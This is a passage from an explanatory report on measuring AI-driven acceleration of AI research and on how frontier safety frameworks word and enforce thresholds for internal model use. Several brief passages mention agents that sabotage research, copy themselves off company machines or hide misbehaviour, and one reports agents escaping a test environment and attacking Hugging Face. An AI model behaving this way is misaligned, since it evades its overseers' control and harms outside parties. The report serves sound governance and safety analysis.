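# Measuring AI research acceleration as a trigger for duties on internal AI use

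## What AI research acceleration is and why internal use matters

AI research acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing part of the research themselves. The companies that build the largest models already give those models much of their programming work, and each new model can do some tasks that the previous one could not. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a person would set off an "intelligence explosion". Nobody has seen one, but a company's own models now help it build better models sooner than it otherwise would, though it is hard to say how much sooner.

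The answer matters because some developers have made promises that hang on it. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it must have in place. Several of these policies contain a trigger: once AI speeds up progress by a stated factor, the developer owes stronger security, monitoring and reporting inside the company. The factor is an acceleration multiple, meaning the pace of AI progress now divided by its pace in a reference period, the past years whose average pace counts as 1x. Two years of progress in one year is a multiple of 2. That is roughly where METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, placed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

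### A model at work on its successor

A developer's staff can use a new model as soon as training ends, while customers get it only after safety tests and commercial preparation, if at all. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from the leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to the paper, researchers often start working with a new model before its release. One participant, who worked at a frontier company, had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. Another said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

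One of the first uses of a new model is to help build its replacement. The version used inside the company also tends to be a stronger tool than a customer's chatbot, which refuses some requests and can't read the company's private code, change its experimental code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can let a model do all three, and that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

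A company's internal models can be more than one generation ahead of those it sells. The Anthropic models behind METR's estimate included three that finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express described all three as unreleased in November. Customers who judged the company by its products would have been judging older models.

### From a faster task to a more capable model

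AI speeds up AI progress by making individual research tasks faster, which raises researchers' output. More research output improves algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less computation to reach a given level of model performance. They can then get a more capable model from the same hardware.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a person's output on a kind of work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, explains that a researcher with tenfold uplift does in a day what would otherwise take ten. This is more than the researcher would gain from nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten never gets ten times as much useful work done per hour as one person.

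Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that trains its next model with three times as much computation, using methods that need half as much for the same result, has raised effective compute sixfold. (Usage varies. Toner and colleagues apply the term to the efficiency part alone, as a change in the computation that a model needs to reach a fixed prediction error in training.)

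Two common measures of AI capability are capability indexes and time horizons. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced model at the time had an 80% success rate on tasks that take expert programmers an hour and ten minutes.

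The speedup from AI can shrink at each step between a single task and research as a whole. Consider a hypothetical researcher who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code for experiments and the rest choosing ideas, watching runs, reading results and talking to people. A model can now write her code in one hour, which is ten times faster, but she needs another hour to check and fix it, so the task is only five times faster. Her whole week's work now takes 32 hours instead of 40, so her uplift across the job is 1.25. Even instant, perfect code would raise this only to 1.33, because the other 30 hours remain. Computer scientists use the term Amdahl's law for this limit on how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

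Suppose everyone at the company gets the same 1.25-fold labour gain. Their extra ideas need testing, but the company has no more chips to test them on. Under Cotra's simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the rate of algorithmic improvement is multiplied by the square root of the labour gain, or about 1.12. Suppose too that half of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and half from bigger training runs. The coding assistant doesn't speed up the growth of training runs, so the tenfold gain on one task makes effective compute grow only about 6% faster. Capability may rise by less still if the model is limited by a lack of data on some kind of real-world work, which more efficient algorithms can't replace.

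Those numbers are made up, but running the same arithmetic backwards shows why a doubling is remarkable. Cotra reasons that if software progress alone doubled the overall pace, algorithmic efficiency must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, she works with 2 to 3 times, and squaring that gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Her own guess for today is higher, around 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster and each further one takes more work. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption about labour and chips. Still, for an uplift of 9 across a whole job, at most a ninth of the old working time can be untouched by AI, so speeding up coding alone would not be enough unless coding was nearly all of the job.

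This is why a programmer can feel many times faster in a year when the company's models improve only somewhat faster. Output counts near the start of the chain need the same caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

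A more capable model can then give more help with the next one, which may create a feedback loop, though this is disputed. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected the gains to compound until AI ran the whole process, while others expected them to fizzle as each unit of research yielded less. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so that research speeds up but still needs them. Toner and colleagues noticed that both the optimists and the sceptics about speed had ready explanations for any contrary evidence, so new data might not settle the argument. This supports tying duties to a measured pace, because a company can find that its rate of progress has doubled without first agreeing on where that leads.

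### Why rules tied to release miss it

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) explains why safety rules that apply at the point of sale, as most product safety rules do, fit AI badly. We crash-test cars before people buy them because the danger from a car begins when somebody drives it. But a thief can steal an AI model before its release, and an employee can misuse it. An AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines, and might do so during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wants developers to keep those tests but also to test for dangerous capabilities before a model goes into wide use inside the company.

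The mismatch is greater for research acceleration, because the effect that matters may be over by the time the model is released. If a company uses a model for four months to speed up work on its successor, a rule that takes effect at release does not cover the older model until the newer one already exists. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of external use, since how a company uses its models now determines which products exist later, and when.

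One study compared four legal instruments as they stood in January 2026. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the United States has the clearest gap on internal use, because its enforcement applies only to systems that a developer releases, regardless of how capable its unreleased systems are. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but neither defines key terms such as "extensively" or gives the state an independent way to check what a company reports. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use without specifying which changes to a system require a new disclosure between summaries. The wording of the European Union's AI Act suggests that it covers internal use, since a company can put a system "into service" for its "own use", with an exception for systems built solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI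 Act* (2025) leaves open whether this covers a frontier developer's in-house models.

Timing also makes internal use hard to regulate, however well the rules are drafted. A release has a date, and an assessor can examine what was released. Inside a company, engineers retrain a model, connect it to other systems and widen its permissions week by week, so there is no natural point at which to inspect it. A threshold on the pace of progress provides such a point without waiting for a product, but measuring that pace depends almost entirely on the developer's own records. Nuclear regulators in the United States keep inspectors on site, and drug companies file trial protocols before trials begin. Kwon and Casper observe that AI has nothing comparable.

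### What the trigger guards against

A trigger on internal use is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities from arriving before the safeguards against them, humans from losing oversight of research that AI does, and a company from gaining a lead that nobody outside it can see.

If a model able to help amateurs make a biological weapon were four years away at the old pace, and good defences against its misuse would take three, the defences would come first. At double the pace, the model would arrive in two years, before the defences unless they sped up too. Chan and colleagues see a reason to doubt that they will. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, and AI has the most trouble speeding up work whose results nobody can score. Retraining workers and writing laws also do not get faster just because a laboratory does. *Forecasting the Impacts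 of AI R&D Acceleration*, the page for a METR pilot study, mentions economic models in which many years of progress shrink into months. Chan and colleagues also allow that defensive tools, such as better forecasting of attacks, could come first, and that acceleration brings forward AI's benefits too. They do not claim to know the net effect.

Chan and colleagues use "oversight" to mean both understanding the research and exercising informed control over it. Their term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can read. People who no longer do the hands-on work may also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. And if the next model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision that people miss matters more. But AI systems leave logs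 of almost everything they do, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which it could not ethically do to its staff. How much checking actually happens depends on the time and money the company spends on it, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push hard towards speed.

Of the harms from internal use, a private lead bears most directly on measurement because it also makes acceleration harder to measure. Companies have a reason to hold back their best models if those models keep them ahead, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will first use the most advanced future systems internally. Outsiders then have to estimate trends from older models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could have argued that, apart from one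 jump, the pace had not changed. The unreleased models made that argument untenable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9x, compared with 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document, because METR had included models not yet on sale.

At the extreme, research could accelerate enormously in secret and become visible only when its products start to act in the world, which Toner and colleagues call a "strategic surprise". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its safety framework, has acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

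More disclosure is the obvious remedy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs them. But details about how a company speeds up its research would also help its rivals speed up theirs. Anthropic gave that reason for removing evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

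### Faster, and faster because of AI

To tell whether AI is accelerating AI research, we need to know whether progress is faster than it used to be and whether AI is the reason, and these questions need different evidence. METR asked them separately at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it strongly warned that its estimate of how much of the acceleration AI had caused was uncertain.

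Progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a developer buying far more chips, hiring a rival's best team or hitting on one lucky idea. AI can also do a great deal of the research without the pace changing. Discoveries get harder to find, and in the past, according to Cotra, developers kept up their pace by hiring more people and adding compute. If hiring stops and AI makes up the difference, the acceleration multiple is 1x, though it would have been lower without AI. Assessors would then see no change if they looked only at capability scores, but a dramatic change if they looked only at how much code the models write.

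Capability indexes and time horizons give evidence about the pace of AI progress, but they don't show whether a gain came from a better coding assistant or a bigger data centre. Uplift experiments and staff surveys give evidence about whether AI assistance is the cause, but they can show large effects on people's work that don't speed up progress in the models. To connect these two kinds of evidence, an assessor needs the attribution share, which is the part of a measured acceleration that AI assistance caused. This requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without its own models, and no such company exists for comparison.

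Whether a duty applies can depend on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Suppose a developer's pace of progress has doubled, with extra chips explaining two fifths of the increase and AI the other three fifths. On a simple additive split, AI alone accounts for a 1.6x speedup. A duty triggered when progress doubles and AI plausibly contributed would bind this developer, but one triggered only when AI by itself doubles progress would not.

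## How safety frameworks word the threshold and what it obliges

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold in their frontier safety frameworks for AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure the speed-up differently, and reaching the threshold commits them to different things. For example, a developer whose pace of progress has doubled, with AI responsible for three fifths of the increase, would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would be far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording is too vague to tell whether the developer would have crossed that company's threshold.

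### Anthropic's two years in one

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024 and has reworded it repeatedly. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for AI that could cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 2026, replaced them with a quantitative threshold, which the company would treat as met once a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

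That sentence could mean either that AI doubles the speed at which models become more capable or that it doubles what researchers get done. Under the assumptions of the worked example in the last section, doubling what researchers get done speeds up the growth of effective compute by a factor of only about 1.21. A company that used the productivity reading would therefore reach the threshold when progress was about a fifth faster. In April 2026 Anthropic edited the policy to specify overall capability and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

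Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a replacement test: Anthropic's models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a doubling test, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
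- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

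In Anthropic's example of "double", compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of this growth in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate in the last section uses the same reasoning.

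The word "expects" matters because it allows the company to act before the evidence is available. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic used it in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on future models and its overall rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were past the threshold.

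Under the fourth condition, the threshold is not met when AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, as at the company in the last section that stops hiring. The question came up inside Anthropic, which decided this because the slowdown could go on cancelling out the speed-up. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

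### OpenAI's fifth and Google DeepMind's "substantially"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This measures staff productivity, the reading that Anthropic ruled out.

The Critical level's leading indicator, which should appear before progress speeds up, is an AI that does research better than top human scientists. Its lagging indicator, which registers the speed-up afterwards, is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

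OpenAI doesn't explain how to tell whether a new release improves on the last one by as much as o3 improved on o1, or how many months count as "several". If several means six, the company would have made two and a half years of 2024-style progress before the indicator was met. In terms of Anthropic's example, effective compute would have grown 243-fold in half a year, instead of the usual threefold.

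This wording predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reported the following month that OpenAI would revise its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company doesn't specify how much faster counts as "substantially" or which years set the historical rate, so an assessor could use either 1.3x or 3x as the acceleration threshold without contradicting the framework.

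| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the speed-up | 2x in aggregate capabilities | 5x in time per model generation | "Substantially" faster AI progress |
| Compared with | Expected pace and fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates, no years given |
| For how long | No minimum; expectation is enough | "Several months" | No minimum |
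| Is AI the cause? | Plausibly, for a substantial part | Yes, the model causes it | Yes, the speed-up results from its use |
| Task-based route | Replace all research staff | Outperform top researchers | Replace any one AI research team |

### What the line obliges

Anthropic divides what should follow into its own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Under its own plans, the company will run "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and for training that departs from the published principles for its models. It will systematically examine its models' tendencies, partly by looking at their internal workings. Its in-house testers should become better at defeating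 its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It will also publish Risk Reports on its progress, subject to outside review.

Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a top-tier state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights, the files that hold a trained model. This would probably take security at roughly SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND defined with the hacking operations of leading states in mind. The argument also has to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, even though AI may have produced much of the evidence.

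A company could therefore complete every moonshot project on its list and still fall well short of SL4. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally because, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts the company's own plans among the things Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do. At this threshold, however, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. It calls these goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on them in public. It completed at least one a month before it declared the threshold met. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal on in-house testing, for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons,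 on 6 October 2026.

The firmest duty that the threshold triggers concerns disclosure. If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them. Whether or not a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those the company has already analysed publicly.

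Anthropic's commitment to delay further development depends on its competitors. It will delay as needed if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. This commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay until its own protections match theirs. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. In all other cases, the company decides whether to pause.

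This is a big change from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about the loss of that unilateral promise. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, a separate and weaker document, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying a model.

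In the weeks after its announcement, Anthropic took steps that went beyond anything on its list of plans. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei presented this as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, from the Russian site The Geek, describes an experimental rule that bars staff from using a new frontier model for research on more powerful models in the first 14 days after its training, except for safety research. If the report is right, the rule limits internal use more directly than anything in the policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering a policy update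 to preserve human control over frontier model development.

OpenAI's framework requires stronger security controls at the High level. At the more distant Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework, so outsiders can't tell how long a halt would last. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

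Google DeepMind's main obligations at these levels are to protect model weights and to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a deployment is acceptably safe. In 2025 it extended its review of safety cases from public releases to large-scale internal deployments of models at its machine-learning research levels. This review comes closest to a checkpoint on internal use, but the acceleration level is worded so loosely that it is unclear when a model would need to be reviewed.

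### Proposals from outside the companies

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) sets the danger line at AI that could triple a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress here includes better training algorithms, prompting, tools and fine-tuning, but not extra chips. If the computation needed to train a model of a given quality normally halves every year, at triple speed it halves three times a year, so after a year the company gets eight times as much from the same hardware. The gain depends on the starting pace, because the tripling applies to the number of halvings. A company that normally halves its needs every eight months would get almost 23 times as much.

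Davidson likens the eightfold gain to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no additional training compute, but starting from a far more capable model. He thinks the gain would probably require AI that can automate more than three quarters of research tasks. He offers all this as a rough note and is not very confident in it.

He wants companies to act well before 3x. His warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. He chose the long window so that a lucky streak is less likely to trigger it. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough. The company then pauses development unless it already has the right protections. If it isn't sure of the cause, it pauses while it finds out.

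Davidson's numbers look higher than Anthropic's because he leaves out compute. In Anthropic's example, algorithms improving at triple speed produce a 27-fold gain, and threefold growth in compute brings the total to 81-fold, which is the doubling that Anthropic sets as its threshold. Davidson's danger line is therefore about the same as Anthropic's threshold, apart from their different reference periods. His warning sign, double the usual pace of software progress, is only 1.5 times the usual overall pace.

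Davidson also sets conditions for continuing, whereas Anthropic's plans describe work to do. He would require a company to have security that can withstand both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AIs, controls good enough to guarantee that a misaligned AI is not corrupting the development process, and a responsible outside body that signs off on high-stakes decisions. He allows exceptions for some lesser measures, such as a published speed limit on development, if a company would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

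*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds without using growth rates. The thresholds came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper has authors at both Western and Chinese institutions. A company reaches the automation threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

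AI agents reach the more extreme rapid-improvement threshold if they can improve themselves or other systems quickly, say within a year, to the point of being able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must do so using less than 100 times the compute used to train frontier models, with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. By that point, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models in internal use. They should also have security that keeps people and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

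Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools and say they are not triggers for action. They argue that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits for the threshold will be too late. The same objection applies to any framework that starts security work only when a company crosses the threshold.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, finds the term vague and proposes an if-then version. After careful analysis, policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff towards spreading existing AI capabilities more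 widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer. Under this proposal, progress could still be much faster than it is today.

IFP does not specify the threshold, which is the hard part, but it makes a good case for writing one down early. People who disagree about pacing often disagree about how much acceleration is possible, so someone who doubts that a 5x speed-up will ever happen gives up little by agreeing now on what to do if it does. The consequence is also easier to accept than a halt, and Anthropic has shown, by moving staff to safety work, that a company can do some of this voluntarily.

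### A ratio or a list of tasks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Davidson each combine a ratio with a task-based test. A ratio is closer to what most people worry about, which is how much time is left to prepare. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which skills matter, so a company that doubles its pace in an unexpected way still crosses the threshold. However, an assessor needs a baseline and must establish what caused the speedup, and an observed ratio is available only after the speedup has begun.

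A ratio also misses automation that leaves the pace unchanged, and IFP considers it possible that even full automation would only keep the current trend going. The oversight gap would then widen, but a doubling test would never be triggered. The automation threshold of Clymer and colleagues would be triggered, because it measures how much a company depends on its agents. Anthropic partly addresses this case with a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could commit serious sabotage. That threshold does not depend on the pace of progress, but Anthropic's plan for it is mainly to describe the risk in its reports.

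Tasks are easier to test on a particular day, including before a model goes into wide internal use, but they stop being informative once models get good at them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research work, but added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced that threshold with the ratio. One proposal for OpenAI would avoid the subjectivity by fixing a time horizon and halting when models succeed at half of tasks that take people two months. That rule is clear, but two months is arbitrary, and a horizon measured on tidy tasks may be a poor guide to the pace of research.

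The two tests work best together if the task test comes first. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks it probably comes last, because an AI that can replace the whole research staff or outperform the best scientists would very likely have doubled the pace already. Zinner noted that in the same week Anthropic declared its doubling test met, it did not think its newest released model was close to replacing its researchers. Davidson's task test is deliberately easier to pass. He suggests about ten research tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do five of them almost certainly can't triple the pace of progress. Passing proves little, but it is a signal for the company to stop and look more closely, perhaps by giving a few employees the model and measuring how much faster they work.

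A test like that will raise false alarms, and companies are unlikely to promise a long halt for each one. It makes more sense for the early test to trigger lighter duties, such as closer monitoring and an outside review, and for only the ratio to trigger limits on development. Anthropic writes that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible, but Version 3.4 contains none for AI research.

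A ratio works worst when rules cover more than one company, because it compares each company with its own past. Suppose one company's effective compute used to grow fourfold a year and another's ninefold, and both now grow 16-fold. The first has doubled its pace, since it now makes two years of its former growth (4 × 4 = 16) in one, while the second is at about 1.26 times its former pace. They are moving equally fast and may be equally dangerous, but a 2x rule would impose duties only on the first.

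## Choosing the historical rate that counts as a year of progress

To check a claim that a company made two years of progress in one, an assessor needs a definition of an ordinary year of progress. The definition must specify a unit, such as effective compute or points on a capability index, and a reference period over which to average progress. On Epoch AI's capability index, a developer's gain of 16 points in a year is either double the historical rate or about the same as it, depending on which past years the assessor picks.

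### From 35-fold to a thousandfold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), which the company has since replaced, defined "dramatic acceleration" as two average years of growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, observed or projected, within one year. It based the average on growth between early 2018 and early 2024.

Anthropic estimated the average yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three rates. The computation used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year. More efficient algorithms for language models multiplied effective compute by another 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, by another 3. The product is about 35. Two years at that rate multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000.

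The rounding has little effect. An assessor calculates the acceleration multiple by dividing the logarithm of this year's growth factor by the logarithm of the reference year's, which gives the number of 35-fold years in the rise. A 1,000-fold rise equals 1.94 of them. Reading "double" as twice 35 would be a much larger error, because a 70-fold rise equals only 1.2 reference years.

The 3-fold figure for later improvements is the least well supported of the three rates. Anthropic took the other two from Epoch's published research but called this one an "informal estimate". Because the threshold is two years of progress in one, the product of the rates is squared, and so is any error in this figure. If later improvements were worth 2-fold a year, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold, and at 4-fold it would rise to about 2,200-fold.

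Anthropic said it had no metric for this component either, so the same policy called for new tests after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It planned to track effective compute only during pretraining, the main training run. If the two components with published estimates, training compute and algorithms, were both growing exactly twice as fast as before, together they would grow 138-fold in a year instead of 11.8-fold. Against a line of 1,000-fold, that would look like only 1.4 ordinary years of progress, even though both measurable components had doubled their pace.

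Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a doubling with an 81-fold rise, which would be only 1.24 years of ordinary progress at 35-fold a year. The policy no longer gives dates for the reference period, and it measures progress in "aggregate capabilities". An assessor who wanted to use the old dates with a capability index would struggle, because the scores Epoch uses for its own index begin with GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

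### Units that add and units that multiply

As with effective compute, growth in time horizons should be measured in doublings. Suppose a developer's time horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to four in the first year and to 16 in the second. An assessor who counts hours will find a gain of three hours in the first year and 12 in the second, and will report a fourfold acceleration that year and every year the trend continues. Counting doublings gives two every year, which correctly shows no acceleration.

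Comparing annual growth factors can also exaggerate a real change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, with the faster trend since 2024, which it puts at a doubling about every 3.5 months. These rates are equivalent to about 3.3-fold and almost 11-fold growth a year. Dividing the second factor by the first suggests that the pace of progress more than tripled, but the number of doublings a year only doubled.

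Index points are simpler to use, since scores on Epoch's index have risen in roughly straight lines and an assessor can compare yearly gains directly. But a point near the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as a point near the bottom.

### The break in 2024

In an earlier analysis, *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, Epoch found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A developer that now gains 16 points in a year is progressing at twice the earlier rate but 1.07 times the later one.

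A change in slope at a chosen date is weak evidence of a real break, because an analyst can split almost any noisy series into a slower part and a faster part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then scores each curve on how well it predicts results over the following six months, adds the next observation to the fit, and repeats.

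Epoch tested four measures for acceleration: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

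WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its data best. One possible reason is that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, at work under such tight limits. Another is that Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

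The 2024 acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch links it to reasoning models and to other changes from about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. A framework that used the years before 2024 as its reference would still have registered a doubling in the rate of progress, and only a test of whether AI doing research had caused it could have prevented a false alarm.

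An assessor has to decide whether the historical rate should include a jump caused by a single discovery. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for two years, and one discovery adds another 10 points in that period. The historical rate is 15 points a year with the jump and 10 without it, so a later year of 20 points is either 1.33x or 2x the historical rate. Leaving the jump out makes sense only if the assessor also leaves out any similar jump in the current period.

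The end of the reference period can matter even more than its start. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates of its own trend with the break in the trend placed at two different models. The pace rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8 (1.86x) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28x) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The reference rate was nearly the same in both cases, but the later break came only two months before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, so the steep slope after it rests on very little data.

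### Periods that stand still and periods that move

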